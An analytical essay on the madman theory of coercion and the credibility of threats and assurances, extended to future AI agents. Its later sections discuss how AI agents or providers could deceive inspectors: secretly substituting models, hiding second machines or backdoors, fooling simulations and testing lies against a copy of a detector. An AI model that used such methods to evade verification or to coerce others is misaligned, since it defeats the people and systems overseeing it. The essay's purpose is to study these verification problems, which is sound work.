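Threatening a 30% chance of destruction is worthwhile here, but threatening certain destruction is not. In Schelling's general form, the target gets 0 by complying, 1 by refusing and going unpunished, and −*X* by refusing and being punished. The threat works if the probability of punishment is above 1/(1 + *X*), and the threatener does best just above that point. In the dam example, *X* is 170/30, so the threshold is 15%.

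The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model could run such a lottery, since they can respond to a random signal that every agent sees. Governments have had to rely on a cruder method, which Schelling calls the threat that leaves something to chance. A leader who says he may go to war admits that he still has a choice, and his opponent will expect him to choose peace. The uncertainty has to come from something he does not fully control. During the Cold War, a Soviet move that raised tensions and put forces on alert would also have raised the risk of war through a false alarm or someone's panic. Soviet leaders could fear this even if they were sure the United States would never deliberately start a war.

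In Schelling's smaller example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and won't slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't have to seem mad, because both of them can see how dangerous the speed is. But the driver can make the threat only by starting to carry it out, so they might crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply.

### What hiding the odds adds

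If a known risk of 30% is enough to make B pay, A needs another reason to keep its policy secret. Suppose half of the agents that threaten the dam would destroy it 5% of the time after a refusal, the other half would do so 55% of the time, and B can't tell which kind it faces. B puts the risk at 30% and pays every agent 30. If B could tell them apart, it would refuse the less dangerous agents, because a 5% risk of losing 200 is an average loss of only 10, and it would pay the more dangerous ones up to 110. Secrecy therefore works here like ordinary bluffing, except that the bluff is about a probability, and the more dangerous agents again get less than they could if B knew their policy.

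Secrecy might make a threat more effective if the target dislikes unknown odds. Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Such a target might concede more to escape a risk with unknown odds than one with known odds. But it would also dislike any unknown risk that remained after it conceded.

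Secrecy about tactics is easier to justify. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, accepts that the time and place of a military response should come as a surprise, so that the adversary can't prepare to block it. But he thinks a state trying to deter an attack should make the size of its response as clear as possible. Schelling similarly imagines a country that announces the limits it will observe in a war but randomizes its flights within them.

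A threatener might also hide exactly what would provoke it. If B knows that A will respond only to a theft of 10 or more, B can safely steal 9. In *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Latham thinks that this kind of ambiguity still helps the United States, which leaves it unclear whether it would defend Taiwan from a Chinese attack. A could also remove the safe amount openly, for example by announcing that each unit stolen makes a response 5% more likely. But A would have to be able to describe every way B might harm it. Myerson warns that adversaries may find an unexpected way to satisfy the letter of a condition while doing just as much damage. He suggests stating general principles and letting sympathetic observers judge whether each side has kept to them.

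Pretending to be mad is therefore most useful to a threatener that can't commit to a lottery or prove its odds. Such an agent may hope that a reputation for madness will serve in place of proof.

### Targets that expect harm anyway

A frightening reputation doesn't help a threatener if the target expects to be harmed no matter what the target does. Myerson writes that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the chance that the harm follows a provocation minus the chance that it comes without one, which is the difference *r* − *s* from the first section. In the dam example, B pays 30 only if this difference is greater than 15 percentage points.

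| Threatener | Risk if B refuses | Risk if B pays | B's average loss from refusing | B's average loss from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an open lottery | 30% | 0% | 60 | 30 |
| Loses its temper when refused | 30% | 5% | 60 | 40 |
| Is erratic all the time | 50% | 40% | 100 | 110 |

The erratic agent is the most dangerous of the three, but it is the only one that B refuses to pay. Myerson thinks people who praise unpredictability have confused it with conditionality, which means responding differently to different behavior. A state may want others to believe that it hardly cares how much it would lose by fighting. Myerson calls this "a kind of rational craziness", and a state that behaves this way is entirely predictable. He adds that if a state hints at war without saying what would start one, it may frighten its allies into depending on it less.

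Abnormal payoffs can also make an agent's assurances less believable. Suppose B would lose 50 by resisting A now, which would settle the matter, or 30 by paying A. B would rather pay. But if B thinks A enjoys extortion and will soon demand another 30, it expects to lose 60 by giving in, so it resists. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus 2017) models a state that may attack even after its opponent has met its demand. McManus explains that if the state would lose little in a war, its opponent fears a future conflict and becomes reluctant to make concessions that would leave it less secure. An unusually warlike state can therefore find it harder to get its way without fighting.

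This objection does not apply to every demand. Kydd and McManus find that threats are widely useful, while assurances are needed only when war would otherwise follow. That happens either because power is shifting or because the parties place too little value on compromise. A target that hands over a fortress becomes easier to attack, so it needs some assurance that no attack is coming. It needs less assurance to make a small payment that doesn't strengthen the threatener, unless paying invites more demands.

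Power makes a state's assurances harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, varying how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. When China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible but its assurances less credible. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to give in when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The crisis was hypothetical, but the results fit some real ones. Cebul and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he expected the United States to remove him regardless. Before giving up his nuclear program in 2003, Libya's leader, Muammar al-Qaddafi, repeatedly sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for his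 removal. The United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened against him in 2011.

In other models, being or seeming mad can bring better deals. In *War with Crazy Types* (2015), Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo define a crazy leader as one who makes unreasonable demands and always takes the most aggressive option. They find that a rational leader can sometimes get a better deal by imitating one, although the pretence raises the risk of war. These crazy leaders resemble the stubborn types in Abreu and Gul's theory, except that imitating them risks war rather than delay. Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff (2017) model preferences that evolve over generations. They find that evolution may favor "irrationally tough" agents, who reject low offers even when fighting is worse for them, because this gets them better offers. McManus objects that both models define madness narrowly,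 so their results may not apply widely.

#### Mad about one thing, or about everything

McManus uses the problem of assurance to predict when a reputation for madness will help. She distinguishes leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally from those who sometimes seem to act without weighing the consequences, for example in anger. She also asks whether the madness seems confined to particular issues or provocations, or part of the leader's character.

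| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On certain issues or when provoked** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| **All the time** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Qaddafi against Reagan) |

A leader who is obsessed with one province can make a believable threat over it, and others can give up that province without expecting to lose another. A bad-tempered leader's threats are less effective, because a determined opponent may gamble that he will calm down. A leader who seems extreme or unstable about everything gives others a reason to fight him now, before he grows stronger.

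### Nixon's secret alert

Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he had reached the point where he "might do anything to stop the war", and predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, an operation Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri describe in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). It ended with B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons on long flights over the Arctic. Nixon did not tell the commanders who carried out the alert what it was for. He hoped the Soviet Union would notice, fear that he was losing control of himself over Vietnam, and press North Vietnam to make peace, but the war continued for years.

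According to Latham, the alert appears to have made Soviet leaders more cautious, but it didn't end the war. Nixon wasn't demanding caution, though. An alert can signal possible danger without making clear what the other side must do to prevent it.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann conclude in a 2017 book on nuclear coercion, as McManus summarizes it, that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to persuade their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. This counts against the idea that a sane leader can easily pass for a mad one. To learn whether a reputation for madness helps, we need evidence about leaders whom others did consider mad.

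### Leaders with a reputation for madness

In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), McManus carried out the first large statistical test of the theory. She used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, then tested whether such a reputation discouraged other states from challenging a leader, which political scientists call general deterrence, and whether it helped him get his way once a crisis had begun.

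McManus found that a leader's reputation for madness weakens general deterrence. In crises, it can also do harm, though it may help under certain conditions. Her analysis suggests the harm comes from a commitment problem, in which others can't trust such a leader to keep the peace.

Conflict could also cause a leader's reputation for madness. A leader whose country is often under attack may become more erratic, and a government that plans to attack a country has reason to call its leader insane. Journalists may be quicker to describe a leader as mad if their own government opposes him. In any of these cases, a reputation for madness would partly measure how many enemies a leader already had, and the result on general deterrence would overstate the harm that the reputation does.

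The results on crises may have the opposite bias. A state that is frightened enough of a mad leader might give him what he wants before a crisis starts, so a study of crises would miss it. The states that do end up in a crisis with him have already decided to accept the risk. This could hide some of the madman's successes, but it can't easily explain why other states target such leaders more often. If madness deterred potential attackers, these leaders should be targeted less often.

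### Three crises up close

McManus's case studies show more of what opponents were thinking. In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia with many ethnic Germans. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had privately called him "half mad", but after meeting him reported that he showed no signs of insanity. British officials worried instead about how much Hitler wanted the territory, and Chamberlain was certain that refusing it would mean war. Hitler also assured him that this was his last territorial demand in Europe, and that he did not want to rule people of other nationalities. Chamberlain and other officials believed this, or hoped it was true, and Britain and France gave way.

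Hitler meant his threat but lied in his assurance. He seized most of what remained of Czechoslovakia six months later, and when he attacked Poland that September, Britain and France went to war. If the British had known his aims in 1938, they would have thought him even more extreme, but they would have had less reason to give in. McManus acknowledges that Britain had many other reasons to avoid war, and that Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win over his colleagues.

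Western officials thought Khrushchev saw war as costly, as they did, but they worried about his temper. In 1956, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that Khrushchev was drunk much of the time and could be expected to act irrationally. In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months before he would sign a treaty ending their military access to West Berlin. The British government feared a war and wanted to accommodate him. President Eisenhower took the risk seriously but thought backing down would gravely damage America's position. Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum in September 1959.

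Khrushchev's act also became less convincing over time. By March 1959, a State Department report was arguing that his mood swings were deliberate. Nixon, then vice president, visited Moscow that July and concluded that the volatility was fake. A decade later, Nixon tried a similar act himself.

Saddam Hussein's case shows that a rational opponent can seem too dangerous to bargain with. A British intelligence profile from 2002 described him as "a judicious political calculator", but also as a risk-taker driven to expand his power. McManus argues that the Bush administration saw his ambitions as limitless, which made it more inclined to believe that he was seeking weapons of mass destruction and could not be deterred from using them. She doesn't claim that this was the only cause of the Iraq War. But if she is right, Saddam's resolve, which the madman theory recommends, gave his enemies a reason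 to remove him.

These cases fit McManus's predictions, but she chose them to illustrate the theory, and there were few well-documented crises to choose from. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to madness. Eisenhower was defending a city his country had publicly committed to, while Chamberlain was giving up another country's territory.

### Anger in the laboratory

Experiments on negotiation are more favorable to volatile behavior. Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens (2006) found that people concede more to an angry negotiator, though mainly when they have no good alternative to a deal. Sinaceur and colleagues (2013) found that negotiators who switched between anger and other emotions won larger concessions than those who were consistently angry, and that their opponents felt less in control of what would happen. Gerben Van Kleef and Stéphane Côté (2007) found that anger can backfire,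 especially if it seems inappropriate and the other side is powerful enough to retaliate.

Anger may be more convincing from someone who rarely shows it, because an outburst is then better evidence that the issue matters to them. McManus cites Seanon Wong's work on the Berlin crisis, which suggests that anger from a usually stoic leader can influence the outcome.

An angry negotiator in a laboratory experiment can refuse a deal, but he can't attack later, as a leader in an international crisis can. People who give in to him need little assurance that he will leave them alone afterward, so the experiments leave out the difficulty of giving that assurance, which seems to have hurt mad leaders most.

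### Unpredictability in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump has openly embraced unpredictability. In 2016 he said that he didn't want other countries to know what he was thinking, and in 2019 he claimed that an approach others had called crazy had brought North Korea to the bargaining table. In January 2026, Latham judged that Trump's pattern of making extreme threats and then retreating had mostly failed to win obvious concessions. In Latham's account, threats over Greenland strained relations within NATO without producing compliance, India responded to tariff threats by strengthening its ties with China, and Russia treated Trump's ambiguous signals as permission to continue its war in Ukraine.

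Latham thinks the madman pose needs three conditions that Nixon had and later leaders lack. Information must be scarce enough that a leader can seem unhinged without everyone immediately analyzing his motives. The adversary must be cautious, as Soviet leaders were. And the erratic behavior must be rare, because if a country is erratic all the time, others come to expect it.

A leader who repeatedly backs down can quickly lose a reputation for madness. Suppose a target thinks a leader is equally likely to be a true madman, who carries out 30% of the threats that others defy, or a bluffer, who carries out none. If the target sees him back down ten times in a row, the chance that he is a madman falls below 3%. An open lottery avoids this problem. If everyone can verify that a device acts 30% of the time, ten peaceful outcomes don't change the chance that it will act next time. Schelling said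 that a crisis which ends peacefully need not discredit a threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. But this holds only if the target already knows that the risk is real.

In 2026 the United States and Iran went to war. In *"Madman Theory" in War*, a release from the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, the sociologist Thomas Reifer argued that both sides were trying to appear irrational but that neither was mad. By then the war had reached a stalemate, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Reifer thought Iran was unlikely to negotiate if it believed, from past experience, that talks were a pretext for further attacks.

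Latham and Reifer blame different failures. If others had stopped believing Trump's threats, he could have restored his credibility by carrying some of them out. But if Iran doubted that concessions would bring peace, more attacks would only have increased that doubt. Neither account is a systematic test. Latham's examples don't show what a steadier president would have achieved, and Reifer was a strong critic of the war.

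### What would hold for more capable agents

Any agent that compares the consequences of its choices would comply with a threat only if complying seemed to make it safer. An agent that seemed equally likely to attack whatever others did would therefore gain nothing from its threats, however capable it or its targets were. An agent that can easily inflict harm has less need to seem mad, because its targets already believe that it could carry out its threats at little loss. But as agents grow more powerful, they may find it harder to assure their targets that they will stop once the targets comply.

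The laboratory findings on anger are less likely to hold for capable agents. Human negotiators concede partly because an opponent's unstable emotions make them feel they have lost control. A target without such feelings would treat an outburst only as evidence of what the threatener might do, and would discount it if a calm agent could easily fake it. American officials began to see through Khrushchev within a few years, using little more than meetings and reports, and an agent with better evidence might need much less time.

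A highly capable agent may also find it harder to pass for one that can't calculate, because its record of solving difficult problems would count against the pretence. Capability doesn't rule out erratic behavior, though, and one AI model has behaved erratically in simulated nuclear crises. Abnormal payoffs are easier to believe, because an agent can be very good at getting what it wants and still want something strange. Its competence in other matters therefore wouldn't show that it was bluffing.

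We can learn little about such agents from McManus's statistical results, because her data concern human leaders, whom enemies can overthrow and newspapers can caricature. Her distinction between limited and unlimited extremism would still matter, because it depends only on what a target expects to happen after giving in. In her scheme, the most useful reputation is that of a leader who will fight for one thing and is otherwise content. An agent would most like to prove the same about itself. If it could show that it was bound to fight over a single issue and bound to leave its target alone once the target gave in, its threat and its assurance would both be credible, and it would have no use for seeming mad.

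An agent with unlimited aims would have a different reason for secrecy. Like Hitler in 1938, it would want others to see its resolve but not how much more it planned to take. If agents with limited aims could prove their limits, targets could infer that an agent offering no proof planned to take more. If they couldn't, targets would have to guess which threateners would make further demands, and might fight some that would have kept their promise to stop.

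Unpredictability would still give A some leverage when the possible harm was enormous. Suppose that even after its best inspection, B sees a 1% chance that A will do something catastrophic, in which case B would lose 5,000. B's expected loss is 50, so B would give up 30 to remove the risk. But if B's doubt is about whether A is sane, B will still have that doubt after giving up the 30.

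## Whether an agent can prove what it is

An agent that wants to be transparent may still stay opaque, either because the drawbacks of proving what it is would outweigh the benefits or because nothing it could show would convince anyone.

### Is the copy real?

Clifton suggests that agents let others inspect copies of themselves, but this works only if the copy matches the agent that will act. A could hand over a copy of a scrupulous agent and then behave differently. Even if B reads the code directly from A's computers, A may be running a second program elsewhere, or may swap programs after B has read the code.

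Customers of AI companies already face a mild version of this problem. A company that sells access to a large language model can save money by secretly running a cheaper one, and its customers see only the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect this. When the substitute was the same model with its numbers stored less precisely, programs trained to recognize each version's style did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the answers could detect some substitutions in larger models, but it failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute. A company can also learn to recognize common test questions and send those to the model it advertises.

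Honest companies can fail these tests too. With randomness turned off, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model, probably because of differences in hardware and software. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers that have made permitted changes or miss modified versions of the claimed model. It proposes checking whether any permitted setup could explain all the evidence. B would face the same difficulty with an agent that keeps learning, because B would have to tell legitimate changes from a switch.

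Cai and colleagues think special hardware is more promising. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. In their test with a small model, using one reduced total output by about 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how such hardware could record a digital fingerprint of a model during a safety test, then show later users that their answers come from the same model. But users must then trust the company that made the chip, as Cai and colleagues point out, so this helps B little if A made it.

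Agents that trust no chip maker could build the machine together. In comments on *Freaky Fairness*, a 2009 post about programs that read each other's code, Wei Dai suggested that two AIs could each rebuild itself from scratch while the other watched. Alternatively, they could agree on a decision procedure, jointly build a new AI that follows it, give the new AI all their resources and shut themselves down. Any secret plans either had would then matter much less. Dai also offered a model in which it is an equilibrium for everyone to submit the same program and hand over their resources. However, the model assumes a construction service that builds exactly what the players specify, and ensuring that is the hardest part.

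The true-copy problem is still the most tractable obstacle to proof. The agents only need to establish which program a particular machine is running, and they can design the machine to make that easy.

### Proving that nothing was left out

Even if B has a true copy of A, A may have changed something in the outside world before the inspection. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that ruling this out would take a lot of resources. For example, A could build a second machine that will demand another 30 next year, then erase its own memory of doing so. A's copy would sincerely promise to leave B alone because it wouldn't know about the second machine.

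Inspectors who check arms agreements face a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking that a country's declarations are correct from checking that they are complete. A country could list its large computing centers and let inspectors confirm what each one does. The inspectors would also have to establish that the list omits none and that the listed centers do no undeclared work.

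B could sometimes check indirectly whether it has seen everything A is running. Suppose A has 100 units of computing power and the program B has inspected uses 60. B could require A to use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, which would leave nothing for a hidden program. But A might know a faster way to solve the puzzles, or have another computer that B doesn't know about.

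It is therefore often easier to prove a threat than an assurance. To make its threat credible, A can show B a machine that will do the harm and let B search it for an off switch. To assure B that it will be safe if it pays, A has to show that no second machine exists, and B would have to search everything A could have touched. Even the threat requires some proof of this kind, because A might have an outside way to stop the first machine. Suppose A convinces B that the harm is 95% likely if B refuses, but B still sees a 40% chance of harm if it pays. Paying then lowers the chance of harm by 55 percentage points. B needs a drop of more than 60 points before it will pay 30 to avoid a loss of 50, so it refuses even if A has told the truth.

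This is the most serious obstacle, because understanding A's mind better does little to remove it. *Commitment and credibility* accepts that no agent could disclose every relevant fact, since even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs might matter. The obstacle is smaller if B has watched A for all of A's existence, or if A has never had the means to build anything unobserved.

### Minds that are hard to read

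Even with a true copy, B may not know what the copied agent will do. *Commitment and credibility* compares this to studying the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have mapped its 302 neurons but cannot explain most of its behavior. A commenter replied that scientists know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas a copied AI would come with everything needed to run it.

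A neural network is hard to understand even when researchers have all of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for studying the internal workings of AI models. It describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

Developers could instead design models to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on computer code while forcing most of their internal connections to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand. The parts a model needed for a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that performed equally well. The researchers could trace every step one model took to choose the right closing quotation mark. But they found such models extremely inefficient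 to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a later design that recovers more of the lost capability by attaching a readable core to an ordinary output stage. An inspector would then have to worry about what the output stage was doing.

Readability can also make an agent easier to exploit, which is one reason to insist on conditional disclosure. Gao and colleagues found that one model tracked nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, and they correctly predicted that long lists would fool it.

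#### Paying to simulate

If B can't read the copy, it can run the copy in invented situations and watch how the copy behaves. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes when this is worth paying for. In its example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI is honest, she and the company share a $50,000 profit, but the AI could instead steal everything. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects it to steal and refuses.

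Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. In one equilibrium, the AI steals 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The company can't do better by making the AI always honest, because then Alice would stop paying to check, and the company would be tempted to steal. If simulation cost $1,000, the AI would steal only 1% of the time, though Alice would check just as often. If simulation cost more than $20,000, she would refuse to deal.

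This works only if the AI can't distinguish a simulation from the real thing, or can't act on the difference. The AI must also be predictable. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI whose choices depend on chance, so simulating it reveals only how likely each choice is. In the paper's version, honesty earns each side $20,000 and theft costs Alice $100,000. The company can make the AI honest only slightly more than 83% of the time, which is just enough for Alice to trust it after simulating it. But her expected gain is then too small to cover the price of the simulation, so she doesn't buy one. The company has no reason to be honest with a client who doesn't check, so Alice refuses to deal.

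Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can choose to trust the AI with less. In one example, the company keeps the AI honest about 88% of the time, because Alice would switch to a safer but less profitable arrangement if it were any less honest. Both sides gain, as long as simulation takes few resources.

A threatener could exploit B in the same way. Suppose B is certain to be harmed if it refuses to pay, and A would gain from harming B even after B paid. A would need to keep its promise to spare B only slightly more than 60% of the time for B to pay 30. B would then lose about 50 on average whether it paid or refused, so anything it spent on simulating A would be wasted.

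Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues note that an agent can influence how expensive it is to analyze. It can obscure its design to avoid scrutiny, or simplify the design and even subsidize the analysis to earn trust. They doubt that the agent could make proper scrutiny free, because an inspector it paid would be tempted to do less work and keep the money.

The difficulty also depends on what B needs to know. B may need only a few simulations to learn whether A would carry out one particular threat, but might need a great many to learn how willing a whole civilization of AIs would be to fight. Complexity is therefore a moderate obstacle to verifying narrow promises, and it might prevent B from verifying broad ones.

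### When the agent is cleverer than its inspector

An inspector less capable than the agent it examines may not recognize evidence of deception even when it can see everything. *Commitment and credibility* adds that two agents of roughly equal ability may have different blind spots, because they have different histories and specialties. One could hide its intentions in a part of its design that the other understands poorly. Cryptographic work such as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a model can have hidden behavior that inspectors cannot feasibly find, even with a complete description of the model.

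B doesn't always need to be as capable as A to check A's commitment. B can refuse to trust anything it can't follow, and an honest A can respond by making its commitment simple enough for B to check. This works for a single machine with a clear trigger. But if a promise depends on A's judgment, such as a promise never to exploit B in any way, B has to understand how A thinks, and a large gap in ability is a serious obstacle to that.

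### Four ways to earn trust

*Commitment and credibility* surveys several ways in which AI systems might make believable commitments despite these obstacles.

| Route | What others check | Who does the checking | How an agent could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readable design** | Its goals and how it decides | The agents it deals with | Change the outside world before becoming readable |
| **Jointly built arbiter** | Whether it intends to keep its word | A far more powerful system that the agents build together | Bias the arbiter during construction, or hide its traces well enough to fool it |
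| **Network of partial trust** | Whether it is reliable | Agents that share its parts or know its history | Mislead or corrupt an agent that vouches for it |
| **Automatic device** | How a simple machine responds to a trigger | Anyone who can examine the machine | Arrange the surroundings so that the machine doesn't work as expected |

A readable design might consist of separate modules that others can inspect one at a time. But an effective agent's reasoning may not divide neatly into modules, and the agent could use trustworthy modules for untrustworthy ends.

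The arbiter would only judge whether agents meant what they promised. It would not punish anyone, which might make it acceptable to agents that disagree about what the rules should be. Each agent would watch the others build it, so none could easily bias it in secret. The arbiter would probably have to rely partly on an agent's origins and on small inconsistencies in its behavior, because even a much larger mind might be unable to read a very complex one. It would also have to keep growing as the agents did. The agents would keep supplying it with resources only if the deals it made possible were worth more than those resources.

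Trust networks would take less effort to set up. If A trusts B because they share many parts, and B trusts C because they have a long history together, A and C can make agreements through B. But trust weakens along a chain. If each judgment in a chain of three is 90% reliable and errors are independent, all three are correct about 73% of the time.

The simplest method is an automatic device, such as the system the Soviet Union is thought to have built to launch nuclear retaliation with minimal human involvement. Others can understand such a device without understanding its owner. But the device can't represent a complicated agreement, and it may respond to the wrong event. *Commitment and credibility* notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken nuclear launches.

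Threateners can't easily use the other three routes because they require more cooperation. A target has little reason to help build an arbiter or conduct an expensive inspection that would only make a threat against it more believable. The agents who build an arbiter might also forbid its use for extortion. *Commitment and credibility* therefore predicts that agents will find it easier to prove their commitments to cooperate than their threats, with automatic devices as the main exception. A threatener that proved its threat this way would still have to give a convincing assurance.

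### Too early to be readable

All of this takes time to develop, and agents may start fighting first. Clifton suggests that early AI systems might be able to launch destructive conflicts before they can design successors, examine their opponents' inner workings or anticipate the conflicts they will face. If so, they might be little better than people at proving their strength and commitments.

An agent that could redesign itself to be readable might also lose too much by stopping to do so. Suppose two equally strong agents are competing for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a fight, whoever wins. If both stop to redesign themselves, they can avoid the fight and share the prize. If only one stops, it falls behind and they fight, and it has only a 30% chance of winning.

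| | Other agent redesigns itself | Other agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent redesigns itself** | 50 | 20 |
| **Agent carries on** | 60 | 40 |

The numbers are what the agent in the left-hand column gets on average. It does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 40, although each would get 50 if both redesigned themselves. If stopping alone lowered an agent's chance of winning only to 45%, carrying on while the other stopped would give it 45. Each would then be willing to stop if it expected the other to stop too. But opaque agents may find it hard to prove that they have stopped.

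Opaque designs could persist if the early contest eliminates agents that stop to become readable. A single winner would have no rival left to convince. Several survivors could redesign themselves to be readable later, but by then each would have had years to change the outside world unobserved.

#### The optimistic reply

An optimist can reply that being trusted is an advantage. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post, Wei Dai argued that an AI's ability to coordinate with other AIs is likely to be important to its competitiveness. *Commitment and credibility* describes how this could lead early, opaque systems to redesign themselves or build more readable successors. A design that agents created deliberately might be more efficient than one that emerged from training, in which case being readable would not make them less capable.

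*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a 2023 post, questions this optimism. It compares two AIs reading each other's code to two people looking at each other's brain scans, and objects that AIs may not have explicit goals they could simply combine. Commenters replied that AIs could negotiate and jointly build successors with compromise values, and that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the benefits of coordinating and find ways around the obstacles.

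The optimistic reply therefore assumes that agents can overcome the obstacles with the resources they have, and that they survive long enough to use the solutions. It also assumes that readable agents can compete with opaque ones and that others can verify the redesign, including what the agent did before it. These assumptions are more plausible for agents that expect to trade with one another for a long time than for agents facing a single decisive contest.

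Even if they hold, bluffers can hide among honest agents that are still opaque for as long as redesign remains slow and expensive.

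## Whether lying or catching lies gains more from capability

Until agents can prove what they are, a target has to judge which threats are bluffs. A more capable target should judge better, but it will also face more capable bluffers. The outcome therefore depends on whether targets can catch bluffers of similar ability often enough to make bluffing unprofitable.

Suppose a bluffer gains *V* if the target believes the bluff and loses *L* if the target sees through it, which happens with probability *p*. The bluffer's average gain is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*, which is positive when *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *L*). If *V* is 10 and *L* is 5, as in the bluffing game, this threshold is two-thirds. If *L* is 40 instead, it falls to one-fifth.

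A loss of 40 is hard to arrange, though, because a bluffer in that game would rather inflict the harm and lose 12. A penalty for backing down therefore can't lower the line below 10/22, or about 45%. To lower it further, others would have to punish the lie itself, whatever the liar did next, for example by refusing to deal with the liar again.

Detectors can also mistake a real threat for a bluff. A detector that called every threat a bluff would catch every liar but be useless. Suppose a detector is equally accurate on real threats and bluffs, a fifth of agents are resolved, and *L* is 5. The target still loses 10 by yielding and 30 by defying a real threat. In equilibrium, the amount of bluffing depends on the detector's accuracy as follows.

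| How often the detector is right | Bluffs for every 100 real threats | Unresolved agents that bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 200 | 50% |
| 54% | 235 | 59% |
| 65% | 371 | 93% |
| 70% | 86 | 21% |
| 82% | 44 | 11% |
| 95% | 11 | 3% |

Below two-thirds accuracy, a better detector leads to more bluffing, because targets put more trust in threats that pass the test and more bluffers can hide among those threats. Above two-thirds, a target can make bluffing unprofitable by refusing only threats that fail the test, and bluffing drops sharply. It never stops entirely, because if it did, targets would ignore the detector's warnings. If *L* were larger than *V*, the threshold would be below half, and any improvement on guessing would reduce bluffing.

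### Why either side might gain

A liar has to invent an account that fits everything the target knows or might find out, which an honest agent doesn't have to do. Capable targets keep better records and check more of them. If each check independently has a 10% chance of exposing a lie, ten checks will expose it 65% of the time. An agent that has made threats before has also left a record of what it did when others refused.

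This argument is stronger for lies about strength than for lies about resolve. A state that claims to have missiles it never built has to explain why nobody sold it the parts. An agent that falsely claims it would carry out a threat is lying about a choice it hasn't made yet, so there may be no evidence of the lie outside its own mind.

A liar can also pick a claim that its target can't check, or mislead without making false claims. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study of the game Among Us in which impostors relied on equivocation more than outright lies. A liar with a copy of the detector can also test lies on it privately. If the detector catches 95% of lies and its errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 different lies will pass. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an escalation in which a deceiver models what its target believes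 and the target must model how the deceiver is modelling it.

Another common argument, that a liar needs to succeed only once, holds when one success is worth a great many failures. If a target catches 80% of bluffs, an agent that bluffs ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But with *V* at 10 and *L* at 5, the agent loses 2 per attempt on average, so it would do better not to bluff. If *V* were 1,000, bluffing would be worthwhile unless the target caught more than 99.5% of bluffs. A single slip can also expose a liar that has to keep up its story for years.

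### When only the cleverer agent can deceive

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model a population in which agents' ability to deceive evolves together with their preferences. Each agent has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels take more resources to maintain. Agents meet in random pairs to play a game. The more sophisticated agent has some chance of deceiving the other, in which case the deceiver learns the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the attempt fails, or if the two are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences. Types of agent that do well become more common.

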